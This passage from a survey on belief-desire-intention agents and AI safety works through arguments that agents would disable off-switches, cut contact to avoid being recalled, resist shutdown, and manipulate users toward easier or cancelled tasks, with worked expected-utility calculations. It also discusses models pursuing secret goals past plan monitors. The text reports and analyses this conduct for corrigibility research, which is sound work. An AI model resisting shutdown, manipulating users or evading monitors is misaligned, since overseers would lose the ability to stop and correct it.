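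How much the proofs weaken depends on which component the designer replaces with a learned one. They weaken least when a learned vision system reports objects to an ordinary BDI program. The checker already tries every combination of relevant reports, so its conclusions about the agent's choices still hold. But the reports may be wrong, and Agiollo and Omicini warn that neural networks can be overconfident.

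The loss is greater when the agent's beliefs exist only in the parameters of a neural network. A checker then has no list in which to look up whether the robot believes that a person is in the zone. Researchers could try to infer the belief from the network's answers or internal activity, but a wrong inference would undermine any proof that relied on it. Many language agents store beliefs as text, which makes them readable again but does not guarantee that the model acts on them.

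When a learned planner replaces the fixed plan library, the checker can no longer list the agent's options in advance, because the planner may produce new ones. *Using Formal Methods for Autonomous Systems* (2020) recommends leaving an autonomous system's high-level decisions to symbolic components, such as BDI agents, so that engineers can verify them.

A designer might follow that advice and still use learning by adapting one of the systems in the survey, in which a decision tree trained on data recommends actions to a BDI agent. The agent receives each recommendation as a belief and decides whether to follow it or rely on rules written by experts. A model checker could treat the recommendations like sensor readings and try every one the tree might make. The designer could then prove that the agent never follows a recommendation to enter the loading zone while it believes a person is there,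 however badly the tree performs. But if the agent's beliefs about people came from a learned vision system that mistook a person for a pillar, the robot could drive into the zone without breaking the rule.

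## 2008–2026: Whether commitment changes the safety arguments about maximisers

Model checking works on BDI programs because their plans stay fixed. The best-known arguments that advanced AI could be dangerous concern agents that work out new plans and pick whichever scores highest. According to these arguments, such an agent would try to stop people from switching it off. The literature on this danger is mostly about maximisers and their preferences and rarely covers agents with intentions, so applying it to a BDI agent takes some inference.

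### Why a maximiser would disable its off-switch

The computer scientist Steve Omohundro made the argument at a conference in 2008. Omohundro (2007), in *The Basic AI Drives*, describes several "drives", including self-protection, and defines a drive as a tendency that will be present "unless explicitly counteracted". The transcript of Omohundro's *AGI-08 Talk* (2009) uses the example of a robot that values only playing chess. The robot will try to stop anyone from turning it off, because it could then play no more chess. It will also try to copy itself to other machines and take resources that would help it play. Omohundro expects the same from any sufficiently powerful system that takes the actions most likely to accomplish its goal, whether it is built from neural networks, theorem provers or something else.

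The philosopher Nick Bostrom generalised the argument into the thesis of instrumental convergence, which Thorstad (2026) examines in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*.

Suppose the delivery robot is a maximiser with a task worth 10. There is a 0.2 chance that its operator will switch it off before it finishes, and disabling the switch costs 1. The robot compares two options:

EU(leave the switch alone) = 0.8 × 10 = 8

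EU(disable the switch) = 10 − 1 = 9

The robot disables the switch, although it attaches no value to its own survival. The switch lowers its expected score by 2, and disabling the switch lowers the score by only 1. In general, the robot disables the switch whenever doing so lowers its score by less than the chance of shutdown multiplied by the value of the task. If the chance of shutdown were 0.05, leaving the switch alone would give an expected score of 9.5, and the robot would not disable it.

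*Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) applies the same reasoning to an AI system that receives a shutdown instruction in its prompt. If getting round the instruction has higher utility than obeying it, expected-utility theory requires the system to get round it.

The calculation assumes that the task is still worth 10 when the operator wants to stop it. If the robot instead expects its operator to press the switch only when the delivery would do serious harm, worth −20, then disabling the switch is worth 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × (−20) − 1 = 3, and the robot leaves it alone. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues built their Off-Switch Game on this idea in 2017. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) summarises their result as showing that an agent will accept shutdown if it is optimising for a human's utility but is uncertain what that utility is.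 The paper objects that this requires an agent that is already trying to optimise a human's utility, and nobody yet knows how to guarantee that.

Thorstad thinks the argument from instrumental convergence needs more premises. An agent may have many goals, and some, such as respecting people's wishes, may count against resisting shutdown. The argument is also supposed to show that people could not stop an agent that was about to cause a catastrophe, but a catastrophe would frustrate many of the goals an agent might have.

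In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow tests the thesis with decision theory and finds some support for it. Even a rational agent whose desires are picked at random is biased towards preserving those desires and towards choices that leave less to chance. Disabling a switch that somebody might press leaves less to chance, so the agent would have some bias towards disabling it, but would be far from certain to do so.

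### Thornley's three theorems

In *The shutdown problem*, Thornley (2024) states the difficulty precisely for a wider class of agents than expected-utility maximisers. An agent in the paper can leave a shutdown button alone, try to prevent people from pressing it, or try to cause them to press it.

The first theorem is that an agent meeting six conditions will try to prevent the button from being pressed if it prefers the button unpressed, and will try to cause the pressing if it prefers the opposite. Most of these conditions seem harmless. For example, the agent must think at least one step ahead, and it must prefer a better chance of getting what it prefers. It must also care only about what tampering leads to, not about tampering itself.

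The first theorem would not apply to an agent with no preference about the button, but the second theorem suggests that useful agents will rarely lack such a preference. Thornley imagines an agent that discovers facts. Its life can be short or long, it can discover between zero and five facts in either case, and it prefers more facts to fewer when the length of life is the same. There are therefore 36 ways to pair a short life with a long one.

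If the agent's preferences are complete, meaning that for any two options it either prefers one or is exactly indifferent, it can lack a preference in at most six of these pairs. Suppose it is indifferent between a short life and a long life with three facts each. Adding one fact to the long life would then make the agent prefer the long life, which would give it a reason to protect the button.

The third theorem concerns patience. A useful fact-finder should be willing to give up 50 facts now for 101 facts at the next step. Thornley shows that such an agent would also give up 50 facts now to prevent a shutdown that would stop it from finding the 101. More patient agents will sacrifice more to control the shutdown button.

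Thornley uses the theorems to look for solutions, because an agent that is certain to leave the button alone must break at least one of their conditions. Besides the six conditions, Thornley assumes that an agent never takes an action if it prefers another available one. An IRMA agent sometimes breaks this assumption, as Rosie did when it fitted the worse tube because it had never compared the two. A BDI agent might likewise leave its button alone because it had never compared doing so with tampering. One could instead infer the agent's preferences from its behaviour and conclude that it dislikes tampering, which breaks a condition of the first theorem. On either description, the agent's safety depends on what keeps tampering out of its deliberation.

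### The same switch and a BDI agent

Omohundro and Thornley do not discuss BDI designs, so the cases that follow are inferences from how those designs work.

In the simplest case, the robot has a fixed plan library. None of the three plans in the AgentSpeak(L) delivery program involves a switch, so the option of disabling it never arises, even if the parcel is worth 10,000. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues make a similar point about most existing AI systems in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024). A theorem prover does not try to keep itself running, because it has no representation of the world it runs in.

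The agent is harmless because none of its three plans is for disabling the switch. A maximiser that chose among the same plans by expected utility would be just as harmless, so commitment does not explain the result.

Now suppose the robot has an open-ended planner, perhaps a language model, that can invent new steps. The robot intends to deliver the parcel and believes that its operator may switch it off. In an IRMA design, two components could propose disabling the switch. The means-end reasoner could propose it if a plan must have at least a 0.9 chance of success and leaving the switch alone gives only 0.8. The opportunity analyser could propose it as a way of avoiding a threat.

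The compatibility filter would let the robot consider disabling the switch, since doing so does not conflict with delivering the parcel. If the robot then deliberated by expected utility, it would compare 9 with 8 and disable the switch. By default, the same filter discards the option of stopping when told, so the robot could consider disabling its switch without ever considering whether to obey it. In this respect it is worse than a maximiser, which compares the two.

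A BDI robot has one advantage here. If its designer asks only for a plan with a 0.8 chance of success, the means-end reasoner can stop at the first ordinary route that meets this requirement. A maximiser that knows about the switch has to compare both options, however good the ordinary route is.

An inspector might want to know whether a robot has committed itself to protecting its switch. *Towards Responsible AI* (2025), a thesis, offers a way to measure commitment in agents that follow a policy and have no separate store of intentions. It assigns the agent an "intention quotient" for a goal. The agent counts as committed if the quotient stays high from some point on and drops significantly only when the agent believes that it has achieved the goal or no longer can. This closely follows Cohen and Levesque's definition of a persistent goal. A high quotient for protecting the switch would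 be a warning sign even if no file in the robot's memory mentioned the switch.

### A standing intention not to interfere

A designer could give the robot a permanent intention not to interfere with its switch. Disabling the switch would then be incompatible with the robot's plans, and the filter would discard the option before the robot worked out that it was worth 9.

*Architectures for Building Agentic AI* (2025) identifies three places for safeguards of this kind in agents built on language models. An adoption filter determines when a possible goal becomes an intention, for example after a person has approved it. An execution monitor checks that circumstances still support the intention. A reconsideration policy specifies how often the agent replans and which signals trigger replanning. The standing intention belongs in the adoption filter, but the robot also needs the monitor, because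 it may discover halfway through a plan that the next step would cut off the switch.

The filter override could still lead the robot to disable the switch. Suppose it works like Pollack and Ringuette's and reopens deliberation whenever a rejected option is better by more than 5 points. For a parcel worth 10, disabling the switch gains only 1 point, so the standing intention holds. For a parcel worth 100, leaving the switch alone is worth 80 and disabling it is worth 99. The 19-point gain triggers the override, and the robot deliberates and disables the switch. The designer therefore has to exempt the standing intention from the override.

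An intention that nothing can override is a fixed constraint, and a maximiser can have a fixed constraint too. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) proves that no single reward, maximised over time, can meet all five criteria for corrigibility that Soares and colleagues proposed in 2015 across a broad class of decision problems. It proposes using several rewards in strict order of priority instead. The rewards for safety rule out some actions before the agent consults the reward for its task. Such an agent, like the BDI robot, would refuse to disable its switch however valuable the parcel. The BDI robot is faster because it doesn't evaluate forbidden options, but this doesn't make it safer.

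Under either design, the robot has to recognise interference. Thornley discusses this problem for agents trained to dislike tampering with a shutdown button, and fears that the aversion might be too weak or too narrow. A standing intention that nothing can override is not too weak, because the robot never weighs it against anything, but it may well be too narrow. Thornley lists other ways to keep people from pressing a button, such as hiding bad behaviour, offering misleading arguments, making threats and building a decoy button. If the designer wrote only "do not touch the switch", the filter would let all of these through.

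Omohundro expects a capable system to treat any barrier as a problem to solve. If its designers gave it a revulsion to changing its own code, it might build other agents to make the changes. This prediction fits an agent that knows what it would gain by getting past the barrier. A BDI agent that filters out an option before evaluating it does not know what it would gain from that option, so it has less reason to try to defeat the filter. But it could still get round the filter unintentionally. A planner that searches through everything the filter allows will sometimes find an option that the filter should have blocked, and it will rate an option highly if that option removes the risk of shutdown.

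The standing intention should also be worded to cover how the robot behaves throughout the task, not only the state of affairs at the end. The essay *Consequentialism & corrigibility* distinguishes "the humans will remain in control" from "the humans will ultimately wind up in control". An agent could satisfy the second by taking control now and giving it back much later.

The essay proposes an agent that scores each plan on whether it will lead to the desired result and whether humans will remain in control, then combines the scores, perhaps as a weighted average. With a weighted average, a good enough result could outweigh a loss of control. An unbreakable filter would prevent that trade-off. The essay leaves open how the agent should handle strange situations in which the concept of "remaining in control" no longer clearly applies, a problem that a filter would also face.

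### Interference that the robot foresees but does not intend

Suppose stop orders reach the robot by radio, and on a long trip it turns the radio off to save its battery. It knows that nobody will be able to recall it, but it doesn't intend this, any more than the patient at the dentist intends the pain. If the radio stayed on but used no power, the robot would not try again to turn it off. A filter that checks only what the robot intends would allow the plan.

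The designer could instead forbid anything that the robot believes will make it harder to stop. This would cover the radio case, but it would also rule out driving through a tunnel, where the signal disappears for half a minute. The robot could not even leave the depot, where the operator can reach the switch by hand, so it would never deliver anything.

A workable rule has to set a limit on interference, for example by forbidding any plan that would put the robot out of contact for more than a minute. The filter can check a fixed limit quickly. But if the designer let the limit rise with the value of the parcel, the robot would again be trading its operator's control for points.

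The robot's reasons for turning off the radio still matter for predicting what it will do next. *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (2026), which draws on Bratman and on Cohen and Levesque, argues that observers should interpret an AI agent's behaviour through its intent, meaning what the behaviour is directed towards. A robot that turned off its radio to save power will probably turn it back on after recharging, while one that did so to avoid orders probably won't. But in either case, an operator who needs to stop the robot while the radio is off can't do so by radio.

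### When the user withdraws the task

The commitment strategies of the early 1990s specify when an agent may drop an intention, but not what it may do to avoid having to drop it. This makes little difference for a robot with a fixed plan library, but a robot with an open-ended planner might foresee its user cancelling the delivery and take steps to prevent it. The last column of the table is an inference about such a planner.

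| Commitment | What a cancellation does | How people can stop the robot | What the planner has reason to prevent in advance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blind | Nothing | By force | Any use of force against it |
| Single-minded | Nothing | By convincing it that delivery is impossible | Anyone making delivery impossible |
| Open-minded | Ends the intention, if it changes the robot's goals | By cancelling | The cancellation reaching it |

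Open-minded commitment is clearly the best of the three once the cancellation has arrived. Before that, the robot may have a reason to prevent one from arriving. If there is a 0.2 chance that the user will cancel, and staying out of contact lowers utility by 1, the expected utilities are 8 for staying in contact and 9 for avoiding it, the same as for the off-switch.

Whether the robot acts on this reason depends on how its planner treats future changes to its own mind. Omohundro expects a maximiser to protect its utility function, because with a different one it would do badly by its present standards. A designer could have a BDI planner ignore such changes, so that it predicts traffic and weather but not whether the robot will still have the same intentions in an hour. The robot would be somewhat less efficient because, for example, it could not save the order most likely to be cancelled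 for last. Thornley doubts that an agent could be useful if it did not think even one step ahead. This robot would still think many steps ahead about everything except its own intentions.

Thorstad is more hopeful about what happens when people ask an agent to stop. He argues that Thornley's first theorem describes agents that nobody has asked to shut down, and that a request can change what an agent prefers. When his dog picks up something foul on a walk, the dog would rather eat it than leave it. Once told to drop it, the dog prefers to drop it, and does. A request gives an agent evidence that carrying on may be disastrous. It also means that carrying on would go against somebody's expressed wishes, which matters to an agent that cares about them.

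Open-minded commitment could give a robot much the same conditional preference. But the robot might still prevent the request, just as a dog that expects to hear "drop it" can run off before anyone speaks. In Thorstad's model, the human decides whether to make the request before the agent decides whether to tamper with the button, so the agent has no chance to prevent the request. His definition of the problem includes a requirement that the agent not prevent requests, but the model does not show how to meet it.

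### Goals that last only while the user wants them

Cohen and Levesque's definition allows a goal to depend on a reason, such as the user still wanting the parcel. A robot that plans ahead may then have an incentive to influence whether she wants it, which could weaken the control this condition seems to give her.

The designer could write the goal in two ways. In the first, the robot's goal is that the parcel arrives, and it may drop this goal if the user no longer wants the parcel. The robot would then have a reason to keep her interested, perhaps by not mentioning a delay. In the second, the goal is that either the parcel arrives or the user does not want it. This removes the reason to keep her interested, but if delivery is difficult, the robot can achieve its goal by persuading her that she doesn't want the parcel. If delivery has a 0.6 chance of success and persuasion a 0.9 chance,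 a robot that chose the more reliable plan would try persuasion. The same two incentives appear in Thornley's first theorem, where an agent may try either to prevent the button from being pressed or to cause it to be pressed.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues find a similar problem in assistants whose reward depends on their current instructions. If such an assistant adds up its rewards over time, it has an incentive to get instructions that bring more reward. Suppose it gets a reward of 10 for an easy errand and 6 for a hard one, and loses 1 by persuading the user to ask for an easy errand. Persuading her and then doing the easy errand brings a total of 9, so the assistant does that instead of the hard errand she wanted.

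A standing intention not to influence the user would need exceptions, because a robot that finds the road flooded should tell her, even though she may then cancel. The designer would have to distinguish informing people from manipulating them, which is at least as hard as defining interference with a switch.

*Corrigibility Transformation* offers a way to convert any goal into one that accepts updates. The resulting agent shuts down when somebody presses its shutdown button, and does not try to prevent or cause the press. An extension of the method covers any new agents that the agent creates. The method does not need a goal about the user's wishes, so it may avoid the difficulty of defining them.

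Commitment can also give people more control when they choose what the agent will be committed to. In *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (2025), a robot tries to increase a measure of people's power. In one example, it can do task A, do task B, or bind itself to do A if a person presses one button and B if the person presses another. Once bound, it can do only the task the person chooses. If it merely planned to respond this way, the person would not know what each button did, so the plan would not count towards the person's power. This robot is a maximiser that commits itself because of what the commitment achieves. The example suggests that what an agent commits to matters more for safety than how firmly it keeps the commitment.

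### Bounded aims and plans that are good enough

The off-switch calculation partly supports the idea that an intention to deliver one parcel is safer than a desire to deliver as many as possible. With one task worth 10 at stake, the maximiser would sacrifice up to 2 to remove a 0.2 chance of shutdown, and with a thousand such tasks at stake it would sacrifice up to 2,000. A smaller aim reduces what the robot will sacrifice to avoid shutdown, but even the robot with a single parcel disabled its switch.

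A bounded intention makes more difference once the task is done. A BDI robot drops the intention when it believes it has delivered the parcel. A maximiser that is 99% sure it has delivered the parcel can still gain up to 0.1 in expected utility by going back to check, and it will do so if the effort of checking subtracts less than that. Each further check keeps it active a little longer and gives it a little more reason to stop people from interrupting it.

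Maximisers can have this advantage too. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues point out that a maximiser's utility function can have a time limit, which gives it no incentive to keep running afterwards. But some BDI agents have goals that never end. The Procedural Reasoning System, for example, could be given the goal of keeping a condition true.

A BDI agent may also be safer because it can adopt the first plan that is good enough. It does not examine every possible plan, so it is less likely to find a strange one that happens to score well. How much this helps depends on the order in which the planner suggests plans. A planner that starts with familiar plans will usually settle on one of them, but if disabling the switch is the first suggestion that meets the standard, the robot will adopt it.

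Finally, commitment makes agents more predictable, and *Architectures for Building Agentic AI* gives this as one of the main reasons to use it. People who know that the robot intends to take the northern road know where to find it. This helps them stop the robot only if it is willing to stop, and being predictable doesn't make it willing.

### When deliberation becomes cheap

Bratman and colleagues justified the compatibility filter by the time it saved, but faster computers could remove that justification. A company whose robots could weigh every option in a millisecond might remove the filter to get better results. The robots would then lose the mechanism that enforced their standing intentions.

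Cariani replies that many plans will always be hard to work out. For example, people plan what to talk about, when to change the subject, or how to finish a half-written script, and computing power alone does not settle such questions. The experiments with Tileworld and language agents also show that commitment can help an agent with unreliable judgment even when thinking takes no time. These are good reasons to expect future agents to keep using filters of some kind.

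They are weaker reasons to expect a filter that protects the off-switch. Comparing 9 with 8 takes almost no computation, and the robot's judgment that disabling the switch would raise its score is perfectly reliable, so a filter designed only to save time or prevent mistakes would not need to exclude this option. The designer has to exclude it for safety and accept that the robot will sometimes score lower as a result.

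### Whether a BDI agent would become a maximiser

Omohundro thinks that powerful agents of every design will come to behave as if they maximised expected utility. An agent may have weaknesses that others can exploit, and his simplest example is circular preferences. Markets and evolution remove only the weaknesses that competitors are already exploiting, but he expects a machine that can rewrite itself to look for all its possible weaknesses and remove them, as long as this does not take too many resources.

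A committed agent can have weaknesses of this kind. Suppose the robot has to cross a toll bridge to deliver a parcel worth 10. If the bridge keeper knows that the robot never reconsiders, he can charge 11, and the robot will pay and lose 1. The designer, or the robot itself, could fix this with an override for tolls above the value of the parcel. After many such repairs, the robot's behaviour might be close to a maximiser's. But each repair covers one kind of loss, and none requires the robot to compare everything it could do. A robot doesn't lose money to anybody by leaving its switch alone, although it will sometimes complete fewer tasks.

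It would also matter little if someone could describe the finished robot as a maximiser, because any behaviour can count as maximising utility when preferences are about whole courses of events. *Consequentialism & corrigibility* discusses a restaurant customer who repeatedly pays a cent to swap a pineapple pizza for a mushroom one, then another cent to swap it back. This looks irrational if the customer cares about which pizza to eat, but not if the customer enjoys making the waiter run back and forth. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues note that even an agent that does nothing counts as a maximiser in this sense.

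One can likewise describe a BDI robot that always leaves its switch alone as maximising a utility function that gives a low score to every history in which it tampers with the switch. This description follows from what the robot does, so it gives no reason to predict that the robot will start tampering.

The argument that powerful agents will be dangerous depends on a narrower claim, that they will care only about the state of the world at some later time. *Consequentialism & corrigibility* accepts that they will have some preferences of this kind, but argues that they can have others as well, as people do. The essay also concedes that an AI that cared only about future results would be better at producing them. Competing developers may therefore prefer that kind of AI, even if the theorems permit other kinds.

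Zhi-Xuan and colleagues go further and deny that a rational agent has to fit the expected-utility description. One of their main reasons is that, for a large class of utility functions, no agent can work out in a reasonable time which choices would satisfy the axioms, so it has to approximate. This is close to Rao and Georgeff's original complaint, with a mathematical result to support it. Their other main reason is that a rational agent's preferences need not be complete.

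### Agents with incomplete preferences

An agent has incomplete preferences if there are two options that it neither ranks nor regards as equally good. Unlike indifference, this lack of preference can persist when one option is slightly improved. An agent that is indifferent between two jobs will take whichever offers an extra pound, but an agent that cannot compare them may still prefer neither.

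The usual objection is that other agents can exploit these gaps. Suppose the robot cannot compare delivering with cleaning. It swaps a delivery job that pays 10 for a cleaning job, then swaps the cleaning job for a delivery job that pays 9. It has lost 1 without choosing something it liked less than what it had. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues report the reply by Thornley and by Petersen that the robot can protect itself by never accepting an option it likes less than one it has already turned down. Since it gave up the job that paid 10, it refuses the one that pays 9.

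To follow this rule, the robot has to remember an earlier choice and let it restrict a later one, which is also what an intention does in Bratman's theory. McClennen's toxin-drinker sticks to a plan in the same way. The coherence argument was supposed to show that agents would become maximisers, but the reply suggests that something like commitment allows an agent to be rational without maximising.

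The second theorem applies only to agents with complete preferences, so Thornley proposes solving the shutdown problem by training agents with incomplete ones. These agents would have no preference between lives of different lengths. The fact-finder would still prefer five facts to four in a life of a given length, but it would not rank any long life against any short one, so it would have no reason to give up facts to change when it is shut down.

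Cullen and colleagues tested a version of this proposal in 2026, as Thorstad describes. They trained simple agents to collect coins on a grid, where an agent could press a button to make the game last longer. The reward discouraged the agents from always choosing the same length of game. The researchers measured neutrality, which was highest when an agent was equally likely to choose each length, and usefulness, which compared the coins an agent collected with the most it could have collected in a game of the length it chose. The agents learned to score close to the maximum on both.

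Thorstad objects that these agents give up too much to stay neutral. He compares them to someone who reasons that, whether or not he goes to jail for tax evasion, he will be better off if he has not paid his taxes. This person ignores that paying makes jail less likely. A neutral agent similarly does its best in a game of any given length but ignores that it could make the game longer. Suppose a short game offers one coin and a long game offers 100. A neutral agent chooses each half the time and collects 50.5 coins on average, when it could have had 100. It still gets the maximum Usefulness score, and the loss grows with the number of coins in the long game.

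The designer of a robot that might resist shutdown wants this indifference. Thorstad's objection is stronger when staying active longer would be harmless and useful, because a neutral agent will pass up those opportunities too. Whether the loss is worth accepting depends on how likely agents are to resist shutdown without such training, and Thorstad thinks the evidence that they would is weak.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues extend the proposal from shutdown to changes of instructions. Their agent would rank two courses of action only if its user gave the same instructions at the same times in both. It would do its best under any instructions but would have no preference about which ones it received, so it would not try to persuade the user to give it easier tasks. They add that nobody yet knows how to build such preferences into agents on a large scale.

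Intentions could undo the safety benefit of giving a BDI agent incomplete preferences. An agent that cannot rank its options must still settle on one, and Bratman thought intentions served this purpose. Suppose the robot has no preference about when it shuts down but settles on a plan to work until six o'clock. If its planner protects that plan from interruption, the robot now has a reason to resist a shutdown at five, which the gap in its preferences was meant to prevent. To avoid this, the designer would have to keep the time of shutdown out of the robot's intentions as well as its preferences.

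## 2023–2026: Language-model agents that store goals and plans as text

People can read and edit the goals, observations and plans that a language agent stores as text, much as they can inspect a BDI program's beliefs and intentions. But a BDI interpreter applies fixed rules to them, while a language agent passes its stored text to a language model and acts on the output.

The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) divides a language-model agent into the model and a harness, the ordinary code around it. The harness writes each prompt (the text the model receives), processes the answer, runs tools such as a web browser, and keeps track of the agent's state. The model retains no information between calls, so for the agent to follow a plan across more than one call, the harness has to store the plan and include it in later prompts.

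### The residents of Smallville

Park and colleagues built a well-known early example in 2023, a simulated town called Smallville whose residents are language agents. The philosophers Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini, in *Language Agents Reduce the Risk of Existential Catastrophe*, describe how a resident works:

1. The program gives the resident a written backstory, with an occupation, relationships and goals.
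2. As the resident moves around, the program records everything it observes as sentences in a file, the memory stream.
3. The file soon becomes very long, so the model scores each memory for importance and picks out those that are relevant to the present situation.
4. The model also draws general conclusions from the memories, for example about the resident's values, and the program adds these to the file. Park and colleagues call this reflection.
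5. Each day the model writes a detailed plan, based on the previous day's memories and the resident's goals. The plan goes into the same file and guides what the resident does, but the model can revise it when something happens.

One resident, Sam Moore, woke up with the goal of running in a local election. Sam spent the day asking people for their votes, and by evening the whole town was talking about the campaign.

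These parts correspond roughly to beliefs, desires and intentions:

| In Smallville | Closest BDI term | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Observations and reflections | Beliefs | A step that removes an old sentence when a new one contradicts it |
| Goals in the backstory | Desires | A separate step that selects which goals to pursue |
| The daily plan | Intentions | A rule for when to keep the plan and when to drop it |

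The last gap is the most serious. If the town canceled the election at noon, the model would probably rewrite Sam's plan, but nothing in the program requires it to. The model could also abandon the campaign because a friend suggested lunch, and nothing in the program would prevent that. An open-minded BDI agent would have to drop the intention to campaign if the cancellation led it to give up the goal of winning, and would have to keep the intention after the lunch invitation as long as it still wanted to win.

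Later systems have only partly filled this gap. Fan and Lan (2026), in *From Cognitive Architectures to Language Agents*, compared older designs, including BDI, with eight general frameworks for building language agents and 42 specialised systems. They distinguish storing an intention from having a rule that acts on it. On their account, a field labelled "current task" is a commitment only if the software also records why the task is still active and which events allow the agent to continue, delegate, suspend or abandon it. Several specialised systems had some of these features, but they found none that combined them all in a form other developers could reuse. Their ratings are provisional because only one person assigned them.

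### Why readable goals might make an agent safer

Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini argue that language agents are much easier to make safe than agents trained to maximise a reward. They think the design reduces three problems.

One problem is that a trainer may reward the wrong thing. Researchers who wanted a simulated robot to stack a red Lego brick on a blue one rewarded it for the height of the red brick's underside, and the robot learned to flip the brick over instead. Someone using a language agent would write "put the red Legos on top of the blue Legos", and the model has enough information about Lego to distinguish stacking a brick from flipping it.

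An agent may also learn a goal that matches the intended one during training but differs elsewhere. In another experiment, an agent learned to open chests with keys in a world where keys were scarce. When it was then placed in a world with many keys and few chests, it kept collecting keys it did not need. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini expect a language agent to avoid this mistake if its instructions explain that keys are useful only for opening chests.

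The remaining problem is that people cannot easily tell why a neural network does what it does. A language agent also contains a neural network, but it stores its beliefs, goals and plans in English. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini compare this to the way we can understand a person's reasons without being able to read their neurons.

They then estimate how much this changes the risk of an existential catastrophe, a disaster that permanently ruins humanity's prospects. They start from the philosopher Joe Carlsmith's 2021 estimates for artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can make and carry out complex plans for a wide range of goals. Each probability in the table assumes that AGI arrives and that the claims in the rows above it are true.

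| Claim | Carlsmith | Large reduction | Modest reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| AGI that is unlikely to seek power is much harder to build than similar AGI without this safeguard | 0.4 | 0.04 | 0.2 |
| Some AGI systems meet inputs that make them seek power | 0.65 | 0.325 | 0.49 |
| They permanently disempower humanity | 0.4 | 0.04 | 0.2 |
| This is an existential catastrophe | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
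| All four | about 10% | about 0.05% | about 1.9% |

Readable goals are supposed to lower the first two numbers because people can specify what they want more easily. Readable plans are supposed to lower the third because people, or simpler AI systems, can spot a dangerous agent and disable it. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini conclude that the overall risk should fall by roughly a factor of ten, but in their two worked examples it falls by factors of about 200 and about five.

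The multiplication also obscures the fact that all three reductions depend on one assumption, that the stored text governs what the agent does. If it doesn't, the reductions fail together, because writing down a harmless goal achieves little and reading the plan reveals little. Suppose there is a 20% chance that the text does not govern what the most capable agents do, and that Carlsmith's 10% estimate applies unchanged in that case. The overall risk is then at least 0.2 × 10% = 2%, however safe language agents are otherwise. By the same reasoning, a tenfold reduction, to 1%, requires at least 90% confidence that the text governs what these agents do.

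### Objections and replies

When the essay appeared online, one reader objected that English words in a file need not have their ordinary meaning. A programmer could write a harness that stores the opposite of every task and reverses it before use, so that an agent with the stored task "do not write a poem" would write one. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini replied that anyone who understood the harness could work out how to translate the stored text. This answers the example, because people can read the harness, but it does not help when the model itself processes a sentence in an unexpected way.

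A more serious worry is that the model might have goals of its own. If asked to plan a Valentine's Day party, for example, it could write a plan that secretly served another purpose. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini think this is unlikely because nobody tells the model that its answers control an agent, and it learns nothing between calls. To pursue a long-term plan, it would have to write something in the agent's memory, where people could find it. They also suggest having an older, less capable model check each plan for danger.

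A critic replied that a highly capable agent would have to learn from its own experience, through further training or through its prompts. In both cases, the model could infer that it was part of an agent. It also might not need to store a plan if it reached the same conclusion independently at every call.

The critic's prediction about training and prompts has held up better than the reply. Van Duijn and colleagues describe harnesses that use reinforcement learning to adapt an agent's behaviour to the results of its actions. *Use and Disuse* (2026) includes instructions that explain to the model how its stack of intentions works. Models in such systems do not have to guess that their answers lead to actions. This removes one of the main reasons for thinking that they could not act on secret goals, though it does not show that they have any.

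Critics also expected developers to train models for results, which might produce effective but baffling strategies and make the written reasoning harder to follow. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini accept that if agents trained by reinforcement learning perform better, developers will invest in them. They suggest using such training only for narrow skills and keeping the overall planning in language. Developers have since gone further and used reinforcement learning on the models that do the planning.

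An example from Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini shows an advantage of language agents over older BDI agents. A language agent is mining the seabed, out of contact with people, when it finds an unknown and apparently intelligent form of life that the mining is harming. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini admit that the agent might carry on mining, though they think a person might too. An IRMA agent would reconsider only if its designer had written an override condition for this discovery, which no designer would have thought to do. A language model could recognise that the discovery matters without such a condition, but it is difficult to make sure that it then changes the plan.

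### Rules around the model

In their survey, Agiollo and Omicini repeat a complaint by Ricci and colleagues that developers increasingly treat concepts such as belief and intention as unnecessary, because language models produce impressive behaviour without them. Other researchers have tried to restore the BDI rules.

One approach keeps a BDI program and uses language models for parts of it. *Contemporary Agent Technology* (2025) describes NatBDI, in which developers write the plan library in a restricted form of English. A language model judges whether the agent's beliefs imply a plan's condition, and if no plan fits, a policy learned by reinforcement learning chooses the action. Developers can still read every plan, but whether a plan's condition is true is now a matter of interpretation. For example, the model has to infer from "a man is leaning on the gate" whether anybody is in the loading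 zone. Another design, ChatBDI, adds a language model to the BDI interpreter Jason.

Other designs start from a language agent and add explicit intentions. In *Use and Disuse*, the intentions form a stack, as in AgentSpeak(L), with the broadest purpose at the bottom. Each intention has a label, a reason for pursuing it now, and a completion condition, which specifies what would count as success and what would show that the agent can no longer pursue the intention. A failed attempt doesn't meet either criterion, so the agent keeps the intention and adds a recovery step on top of the stack.

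This is close to single-minded commitment and has the same weakness. The agent records why it is pursuing the purpose, but neither condition for ending the intention covers the case where that reason disappears. If a customer cancels a delivery, the model has to take the cancellation to mean it can no longer pursue the delivery. Because the rule is a written instruction, it also works only if the model follows it.

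*Prospective Memory for Proactive LLM Agents* (2026) relies more on the harness to keep intentions alive. It stores each pending intention as a record with five parts:

m = ⟨id, g, c, ω, P⟩

Here id is a name, g the objective and c an optional condition for acting on it. The symbol ω shows whether the intention applies once or repeatedly, and P lists the observations that support it. For example, an assistant might store the objective of warning its user about a late parcel, with a delay notice as the condition. The intention stays on the pending list even if nobody mentions the parcel again, and the harness exempts the supporting observations from the usual deletion of old memories. None of the record's five parts specifies when to give up the intention.

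An intention can also specify when to act. *Proactive AI* (2026), which draws on Bratman and on Cohen and Levesque, describes an agent that stores messages it intends to send later, along with occasions for reconsidering them. For example, an agent that plans to ask tomorrow whether a parcel has arrived can cancel the question if the user reports the delivery first.

Some designs use numbers to decide when to replan. In *Reflex First, Reflect Later* (2025), a language model plans several steps ahead, such as walking to an object and picking it up. The agent then follows the stored plan and calculates how far the world has moved from its state when the model made the plan. It replans when

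Stale(t, τ) ≥ δ

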